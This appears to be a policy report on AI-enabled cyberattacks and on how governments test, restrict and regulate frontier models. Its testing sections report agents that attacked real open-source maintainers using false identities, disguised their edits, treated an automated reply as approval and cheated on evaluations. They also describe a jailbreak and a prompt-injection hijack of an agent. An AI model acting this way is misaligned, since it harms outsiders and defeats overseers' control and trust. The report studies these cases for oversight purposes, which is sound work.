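Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos in May, but Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said this was "not an excuse for inaction" and made it more important for them to act. Large US banks had early access and were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that euro-area banks were still excluded in July.

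The American case suggests that banks act faster on a list of their own flaws than on a general warning. Such a list also gives managers specific fixes to pay for. Elderson was right that a bank can improve its patching without Mythos, but an ECB action plan may describe excellent procedures without identifying a flaw that a model would have found in an afternoon.

### Have businesses acted?

Outside finance, there is little sign so far that the warnings changed much, partly because most of the available figures measure something else.

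Later in April, ministers followed the open letter with a "cyber resilience pledge", which they asked nearly 200 business leaders to sign. Companies that sign promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, adopt basic protections such as Cyber Essentials and join the NCSC's Early Warning service, according to City AM's *Ministers urge cyber crackdown as Anthropic AI fears grow*. Nearly 200 is the number of leaders asked, not the number who signed. Signing would also be weak evidence that a company had changed its practices, since a large company may already have been doing all of this.

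#### Cyber Essentials

City AM reported that only 1% of UK businesses held a Cyber Essentials certificate. This makes take-up look slightly worse than it is, because the figure includes businesses with no employees. A self-employed plumber with a phone and a laptop, for example, should still install updates but probably doesn't need a certificate. Only about 1.4 million of the UK's 5.5 million or so private businesses employ anyone. One percent of all businesses is around 55,000, so if employers held all the certificates, about 4% of employers would have one.

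Even 4% is very low for a scheme that has existed since 2014. Lack of awareness is part of the reason. Only 12% of businesses in the government's 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey had heard of Cyber Essentials.

The 1% figure dates from the month of the open letter, so it is only a starting point. To measure the letter's effect, the government would have to compare the number of new certificates before and after April and allow for the discount it introduced in November.

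#### Early Warning

Early Warning notified 8,500 organisations in the year to August 2026, more than four times the number of attack reports that the NCSC received. Many of these organisations presumably hadn't noticed the problem or had told nobody about it, although some alerts will have been false alarms.

This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of members, because each notification gave somebody a chance to act. But the figure doesn't measure how many organisations read the alert or removed the intruder. The NCSC could find out by checking some of the same addresses again a week later.

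#### Surveys of firms

The Cabinet Office says that cyber attacks affected "a record 43%" of UK companies in 2025. The word "record" is doubtful because the 2024 edition of the government's own breaches survey reported 50%, so the claim holds only if the Cabinet Office used a different measure. The 43% figure also predates all the warnings in this report, and a blocked attack may count as much as one that stopped a factory.

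In a survey of 250 UK security chiefs by Absolute Security, 42% of organisations lacked a formal cyber resilience strategy (Ingham, 2026, *AI cyberattack on UK is inevitable, warns AI minister*). Absolute Security sells resilience software, so it has an interest in a high figure. But a firm that employs a security chief is better prepared than most, and the share without a strategy is probably higher among small firms.

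The PHP flaws in October, six months after the letter, gave a more direct test of behaviour. IPinfo found that fewer than a quarter of the cloud servers it counted showed a fixed version after two weeks. The count was global, so it can't measure the effect of a British letter, but it does show that many owners were still slow to patch when the danger was severe and in the news.

The government has taken some of the steps it asks of others. ITPro reported in October that two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

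### Does the advice fit the attacks?

Low take-up of the old advice matters more because the NCSC's figures suggest that attackers were mostly getting in by familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, ITPro reported, and the official advice addresses all four.

| Route into the organisation | Main advice against it | How an attack could still succeed |
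|---|---|---|
| Public-facing application | Patch quickly and remove systems that don't need to be online | The attacker strikes before a patch exists |
| Deceptive message | Use multi-factor authentication and protection against malicious software | An employee approves a false login |
| Misused account | Limit what each account can do and watch for strange sign-ins | The account belongs to a trusted supplier |
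| Remote-access service | Put it behind a VPN, or switch it off | The VPN itself has a flaw |

The advice fits well, but the 88% describes where intruders came in, not how many of them basic security would have stopped. The first route includes both a company that ignored a patch for a year and one breached through a previously unknown flaw. An attacker who used the PHP flaws before the patch came out would be counted there too, even though faster patching wouldn't have helped the victim.

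The figure also covers only large organisations in the year ending in August, before OpenAI released the Astra models. If AI makes unknown flaws easier to find, attackers could keep using the same four routes while patching prevents a smaller share of attacks. The NCSC could test this by publishing how often a patch was available when the attacker got in.

### Does certification reduce losses?

The insurers' figure of 92% fewer claims may partly reflect how careful the organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls already were. The figure means that these organisations claimed 0.08 times as often as the others. If they would have claimed only a quarter as often even without the controls, the controls would account for a ratio of 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32, or a 68% reduction. That would still be an excellent result for a cheap scheme. The quarter is only an assumption, though, and a larger existing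 difference between the groups would mean that the controls explain less of the reduction.

Researchers at Lancaster University avoided this problem by studying the controls directly. They took 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet and worked out what would happen in small firms' networks with and without the controls. The controls stopped or weakened nearly all of the attacks. But the study dates from the 2010s and dealt with common, ready-made attacks, so it doesn't show how a certified firm would fare against a model that adapts when its first attempt fails.

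The government could get better evidence from its own discount on certificates. If more firms apply than it can pay for, it could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the losses of firms that were offered the discount with the losses of those that weren't. Because the choice would be random, a difference in losses would be hard to attribute to one group being more carefully managed.

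### Can small firms follow the advice?

City AM noted in April that many companies lack the money or expertise for advanced defences, which is a strong objection to a letter addressed to firms of every size. A garage with six employees can't hire people to watch its network at night, as a bank can, and it may not know which of its systems are online.

Small firms also depend on their suppliers for patches, often for software that runs on another company's servers.

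#### Money and help

The measures on offer are small compared with the number of firms. The cheapest basic certificate cost £320 before tax in 2025. At a 75% discount, the government's £2.4 million fund would pay £240 towards each certificate and cover at most 10,000 firms, less than 1% of UK employers. A firm may also have to replace old computers before it can pass, which often costs more than the fee.

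In December the government added £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses use NCSC services and respond to incidents. That is about £64 for each of 1.4 million employers. The money could still help if the NCSC spends it on shared services such as Early Warning, which cost very little to extend to another firm. Small firms that report a ransomware attack to the police can also get support from specialist cyber officers.

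#### Making suppliers responsible

The alternative is to put the duty on the companies that small firms depend on. The EU has started to do this with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning about it and give fuller details within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. They must also inform affected users. British customers may benefit too, since a manufacturer that sells in both markets will usually publish the same warning and patch in both.

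The Act's main requirements for products, including security updates, apply only from December 2027. The reporting duty applies only once somebody exploits a flaw, so it would not have sped up the stalled PHP repair.

The UK bill takes a similar approach to services. Ingham reports that in 2025 the government expected the bill to bring around 1,000 service providers under mandatory cyber security rules. One provider may look after hundreds of small customers, so regulating it can protect many firms that will never read an open letter. The PHP figures support this approach, because sites were far more likely to get the patch within two days if a hosting company installed it for them.

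But the bill covers only medium and large managed service providers, so it would not apply to a three-person IT company that looks after the local dentist, garage and primary school.

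## How can governments test a model before wide release?

By testing a model before wide release, a government may learn how dangerous it is while the developer can still add safeguards or limit access. Once attackers have the model, a small IT company can do little about it. AISI and CAISI test models with the developer's consent. The European Commission can require access but has much less testing experience.

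### The steps of a test

#### Agreeing on access

Before a test starts, the government and the developer agree on which model will be tested, who may use it and what the testers may publish. AISI announced a wider research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, adding to its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Testers who need a developer's consent can report only on the models the developer gives them. A developer that expected a bad result could hold back its most worrying model, and outsiders might never learn that the model existed.

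#### Choosing the version and the safeguards

Testing a model with its usual safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Testing it without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who stole it or found a way around them. For the second kind of test, AISI switches off the developer's cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking.

Both results can be misleading. The first may no longer hold once somebody publishes a way around the safeguards, and the second overstates the danger from a typical user.

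Developers also keep adjusting a model until its release, so the version a government tests may behave differently from the one customers receive. A government that tests only once, several weeks before launch, has to trust that later changes didn't matter.

#### Allowing enough time

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. At that pace, its 11 successful runs would take almost 20 days if run one after another. Testers can run several attempts at once, but each attempt needs its own copy of the network, and the developer must supply enough computing capacity.

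A short access period favours short exercises, which the best models now solve every time. Failing a brief test is weak evidence that a model would fail with more time.

#### Reading more than the score

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer can score highly without the skill the test is supposed to measure. A model may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Testers therefore have to read what the model did, and preferably its reasoning, which they can see only if the developer gives them access.

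#### Reporting and publishing

When testers report a fault to the developer first, the developer has a chance to fix it before attackers hear of it. In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

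CAISI first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws. Its team then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. This is a good result for voluntary testing, but CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version, so customers were already using a product with these flaws.

Publication helps everybody else prepare, but often comes late. AISI published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

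### When AISI's own agents attacked outsiders

Testers also have to keep the model contained, which AISI failed to do in July 2026. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent being tested had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

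AISI had run seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

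A maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert and found no real-world harm, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI admits that several attempts failed only because a person was careful.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. The access was meant to let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI named the simulated networks they were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI notes in its account, did not say how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the rules even with correct instructions.

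AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It promised tighter network controls, monitoring during tests and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR.

By December AISI was running Zero Energy with the internet off, Mathur reports, which protects outsiders at some cost to realism.

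### The test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI used the incident to design a new test of whether OpenAI's next model would do something similar. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software the target uses. AISI ran the test before OpenAI released the model to the public, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

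The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. The agent received a difficult hacking challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and, in most scenarios, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Another AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, made up the response to every command, so the agent seemed to have internet access but nothing it did could reach a real person.

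GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had asked for or suggested such an attack. GPT-5.5 never tried this, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios.

A typical attack began when the agent noticed that the target used a piece of open-source software. It looked up the maintainer, wrote and tested the malicious code, and created an account under a false name. Many runs ended there because the agent couldn't get past a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The rates might have been higher if AISI had allowed more than 200 turns.

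The 100 scenarios included ten in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often during early testing, but these raised its result only slightly if the 29.2% covers all scenarios equally. It made a complete attack in 26 of 50 runs in those ten, which would put the rate in the other 90 at about 27%.

#### Permission and clearer instructions

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. Each request got the same automated reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

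Asking is an improvement, but it helps only if a person is there to answer. Companies that leave agents running overnight with a standard "continue" message could have the same problem.

The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). Anyone who runs an agent can add the same sentence for free, but an 8% chance of attacking a stranger is far too high to rely on instructions alone.

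#### How far can the result be trusted?

The 29.2% comes from scenarios that AISI designed to bring out attacks on people, and AISI had turned off the classifiers, which would probably have blocked many of those attacks. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks people in ordinary use.

The model also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. This suspicion may have made it attack more freely, so the test may exaggerate the danger. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real. Its suspicions also sometimes rested on mistakes, as in one run where it decided that a 64-character string was fake because it had counted only 63 characters.

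#### What did the finding change?

OpenAI published results from an early version of AISI's test in its system card of 3 September, the technical document released with the model. AISI's full report came out on 28 September. Readers of the system card could therefore learn of the problem when the model came out, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts the outside findings with the more flattering comparison in OpenAI's announcement.

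OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both this result and AISI's apparently opposite one could be right, because a model can behave better on average but worse under pressure. Most programming tasks give an agent no reason to attack anybody, while AISI's scenarios left it with a hard problem and no obvious way forward.

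Souly and colleagues don't report any change that OpenAI made to the model or its launch because of their test, but they conclude that developers need secure test environments and monitoring as well as better-behaved models. The test is probably most useful to other people who use agents, who can learn from it that vague limits are dangerous and that an automatic reply can look like consent.

The test could also have missed other kinds of misconduct, because AISI looked for a kind it had already seen. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, AISI acknowledged this limit and called finding new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

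### CAISI's agreements

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order did not give the government a right to run its own tests, which CAISI runs by agreement with developers.

CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those five companies include most of the leading American developers, but neither announcement mentions Meta.

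*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards institute that includes CAISI, gives the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. This gives the testers an advantage over an ordinary laboratory, because they can compare a model's abilities with what the intelligence services know about real attackers.

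By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The figure shows that the arrangement works in practice, but not what CAISI found or whether any developer made changes. The announcement also doesn't say how long before release a company must provide its model, or what happens if CAISI finds a serious danger.

CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. Good relations with developers probably help it get models early, but they also give it a reason to avoid embarrassing a company in public. Much of its work is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this affects its findings.

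CAISI and AISI also test some models together. In July they published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber capability. Once a model like this is publicly available, governments can examine it without the developer's help, but attackers also have access to it by then.

### What can the EU test?

The Commission has the legal power to evaluate models, and its implementing regulation lets it ask for the weights. Evaluations need staff, and the AI Office's safety unit has about 40, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code of Practice's drafters expected it to concern 5 to 15 companies, which would leave about three to eight people for each, and they also have to read incident reports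 and answers to information requests.

The Commission can hire outside experts and draw on ENISA, but the testers need somewhere to work. They can question a model from a laptop connected to the developer's server. They need specialised computers to run the model's weights, and considerably more than that to protect the weights from foreign intelligence services.

#### ENISA and Mythos

Voluntary access can be slow to arrange. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May 2026, after lobbying by the EU. Months of talks about the type and scope of access followed, and the US government complicated them by temporarily restricting foreign access to the model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

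In June, it was still unclear how much access Anthropic would get to the EU's own systems through Mythos, according to Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*. ENISA had good reason to worry about this, because if an agency looks for flaws in its network with a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer may see the flaws too.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then, selected partners had already had access to the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

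The success was only partial, because Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission said ENISA would not get. Findings about Mythos 5 may still apply to Mythos 5.1, but ENISA cannot check whether they do.

The Commission had held enforcement powers for more than five weeks when ENISA got access. Its spokesman attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that the Commission had not used those powers. The possibility that it would use them may have encouraged Anthropic to reach an agreement, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

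### Staged release

Mythos 5 could be new to ENISA but already in use elsewhere because Anthropic releases its strongest models in stages. In a staged release, selected organisations get the model first, and the public gets it later or never. This gives defenders time to repair their systems and governments time to test the model before any wide release.

About 40 organisations received the first Mythos model through Project Glasswing in April, according to Diena.lt, and so did AISI. The partners weren't testing the model for the public's benefit, though they probably learned a lot about it.

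OpenAI restricts access more by user than by model. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, introduced in February 2026, lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for work the models would otherwise refuse. OpenAI planned to give GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features first to a group of testers and then to participants in the Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers get a version with stricter limits.

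OpenAI's approach lets a small security firm apply, whereas Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies. But it depends on OpenAI's checks, because a criminal who passed them with a false identity would get the more capable version. Neither scheme protects outsiders from an agent that attacks them during the developer's own tests.

#### Who gets in first?

The developer decides who gets access first, and governments' access has varied widely. AISI had tested the first Mythos model and published its results within a week of Anthropic's announcement. ENISA waited until September for access to a model in the same family. Germany's cyber agency had to rely on what its British and American counterparts told it. At the end of June, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on cooperation in AI safety.

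Early access can also end. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, that AISI did not get early access to Mythos 5.1 either. If this one anonymous source is right, even the government institute with the most experience of testing these models can lose early access from one version to the next.

Unequal access matters because only a government that has tested a model can tell its hospitals and power companies which weaknesses to fix first. Other governments can only pass on general advice, which organisations find easier to put off.

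### Outside auditors and US state laws

Governments can rely on private companies for some of the testing. Irregular, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Private testers may be quicker to hire than civil servants, but if the developer pays them and can choose another company next time, they have a reason to soften their criticism.

Unlike a tester, an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures, and can do that without using the newest model. A good audit might have found that nobody was watching a test environment, but it would be less likely to discover that GPT-6 Astra wrongly treats an automated message as permission.

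The voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditors. A company that released a model before its auditor had finished would break the accord but not the law, unless it misled its customers about the audit.

Some states have gone further, mostly by requiring developers to publish information:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, or before, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part.
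- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely.
- **California's SB 813**, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.
- **Illinois's SB 315** deals with independent audits, which can take place at fixed intervals and need not come before any particular release.

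SB 53 therefore requires only a document by the time of release. A developer can comply by truthfully writing that no outside evaluator took part. Embarrassment at admitting this may lead some companies to invite one, especially if their competitors have, but a company that doesn't mind can still release the model without outside evaluation.

SB 813 offers developers a reward for being checked by certifying bodies. Those bodies might compete for customers by being lenient, so the state would have to oversee them.

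### Should access be voluntary or compulsory?

| Route | Can the developer refuse? | Must a test come before release? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes | No |
| CAISI | Yes, by not signing an agreement | No |
| ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Yes | No |
| Commission evaluation under the AI Act | No, it risks a fine | No |
| White House accord | Yes | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | It must publish information, but can refuse an outside test | No |

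Voluntary access has worked best where the two sides know each other. OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6 Astra that showed its full reasoning, and AISI turned off the classifiers. The researchers could see from the agent's actions that it attacked after an automated reply, but they needed the reasoning to see that it had recognised the reply as automated. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the demand specified and leave the testers to work out the rest.

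An institute that needs a developer's goodwill might soften its conclusions, but AISI's relationship with OpenAI offers some evidence against this. In September AISI published a finding that contradicted OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra, and by December it had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Other developers might react differently, and nobody outside AISI can know what it decided not to publish.

The better argument for mandatory testing is that it covers more models. Voluntary testing misses any developer that refuses, and a company that cuts corners on safety has the most reason to refuse. It also lets a company that otherwise cooperates withhold a particular version, as Anthropic did with ENISA.

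The Commission's power may be least certain before a model's release, when the Commission would need it for testing, because developers can argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model they haven't yet placed on the market. The procedure may also take so long that the developer launches the model before it finishes.

Voluntary and compulsory testing can support each other. A developer that knows the Commission could order an evaluation later has a reason to agree to a quicker one now, on terms it can influence. Britain cannot order an evaluation if a company stops cooperating with AISI.

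To close the gap, legislators could require developers to offer each frontier model to a public testing body a fixed number of days before release, without making release depend on that body's approval. The right number is hard to choose. Two weeks would be enough for many short exercises but barely enough for successive slow attempts at something like Zero Energy, and each extra week delays access for defenders as well as attackers.

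### Can the testers become targets?

Any organization that tests frontier models holds information and access that spies and criminals want. It may have access to a model without safeguards, which an attacker would need to repeat AISI's results. It may also know of software flaws that nobody has fixed. Irregular says that during its tests, GPT-6 Astra discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and in mobile systems. Until the software's makers issue patches, stolen test notes could help attackers exploit those vulnerabilities.

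The Decoder noted in May that giving the Commission access to a model could become a security risk. Having more bodies test a model makes it harder for a developer to hide a problem, but it also gives thieves more places to try to steal the model from.

Letting testers use a model on the developer's servers is safer than giving them its weights, because the developer can cut off a stolen account within minutes but nobody can recall stolen weights. The Commission would be wise to ask for weights only when a test can't work without them.

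A test can also reveal information about the tester to the model. In April, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an agent in an isolated environment and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

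## Can a government delay or stop a release?

If testing shows that a model is dangerous, a government still needs a separate power to keep it from the public. In June 2026 the United States had no law for approving AI models, but the Commerce Department took two out of use worldwide within hours by sending Anthropic a letter under export control law. The department had previously applied that law to AI mostly to keep advanced chips from buyers in China.

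### The June restriction

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the scheme was voluntary and that the White House said it did not impose mandatory licensing.

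A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only around 50 organisations could use it, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. This included its own foreign employees, unless they were permanent US residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Americans lost access too, although they could legally have kept using the models.

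#### Why the government acted

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

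Anthropic gave a different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter contained no details of the danger and that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models.

If that is right, the order took very little away from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic was testing its own defence. There was also some independent reason for concern. The Stack reported that AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, had written on 9 June that his colleagues had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found one,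 which doesn't contradict Davies, since his team hadn't finished.

The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking ability. It was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The Amazon report is enough to explain why officials looked at Fable 5, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials would have treated a company they liked the same way.

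#### How it ended

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restriction on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Bove called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. His department could reimpose the restriction if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

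Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although the filter interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing capacity to help test them.

The order therefore secured these promises in 18 days, which a testing institute that depends on consent would have struggled to do. Their effect on safety is less clear, because Anthropic says that CAISI considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong.

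### Was the order legal?

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Such letters usually concern sales to specific customers, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

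Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce had relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off civilians in Britain. Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

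It is harder to say whether using a model counts as exporting it. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay on the server. Under the export rules, a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to their home country. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

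Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This copies some of the model's abilities without the rival seeing the weights. But export law already has a similar case. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs doesn't count as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

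Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests the government could also argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. This might justify banning certain answers, but banning all use would depend on the safeguards being inadequate, which was the point in dispute. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls don't clearly cover it.

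The government has a much easier case for restricting foreign employees who handle the weights than for restricting ordinary customers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later. The government's authority over AI models remains unsettled, as Tech Policy Press wrote after the order was first eased.

### How an export rule differs from a safety approval

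| | The June export rule | A safety approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the authority | Who may receive the model? | Is the model safe enough to release? |
| Users covered | Foreign nationals | Everyone |
| Timing | At any time, here three days after release | Normally before release |
| What the developer must provide | A licence application for foreign users | Evidence that the model meets set criteria |

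If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, an American criminal could have used it without breaking the June rule. A safety rule would have applied equally to American and foreign criminals, and would have set out in advance what Anthropic had to prove.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for evaluating these risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds. With Fable 5, for example, the government could have ordered Anthropic to block the Amazon technique by a certain date while keeping the model available.

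Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft a standard for judging jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. It is sensible to compare a model with what attackers already have, but governments shouldn't leave the scoring to companies that lose money when a model goes offline.

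### What could other governments have done?

The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). Britain has no power to make a developer withdraw a model. Such a power would not have helped in June, when British users wanted a model that another government had taken away.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act. It must hear from the developer first, except in urgent cases. Its order would apply to the EU market, so a developer could comply and still sell in America, whereas a US order against an American developer can affect customers everywhere.

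China already has a system closer to licensing. Since August 2023, it has required public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The system was designed largely to control content, so it offers little guidance on judging a model's hacking ability.

#### The effect on allies and businesses

The Next Web reports that ENISA and NATO were among the organisations that lost access. This can't be quite right for ENISA, which was still negotiating at the time and started testing Mythos 5 only in September. The number of foreign organisations that lost Mythos 5 was probably much smaller than the 200 institutions in 15 countries mentioned in Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Those institutions had access to Mythos Preview, the April model, which the order didn't cover.

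Fable 5 had far more users. Companies whose software sent work to it automatically had to find a replacement without notice. Anthropic's older models were still available. If the licence requirement had lasted, American companies would also have had to check whether foreign staff or contractors could reach the model through internal tools.

The episode was short, but it made a strong impression on governments. French leaders called for faster support for the AI company Mistral, and in the House of Lords Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies had become a national security weakness. Lawfare reported that the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

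### Developers' own delays

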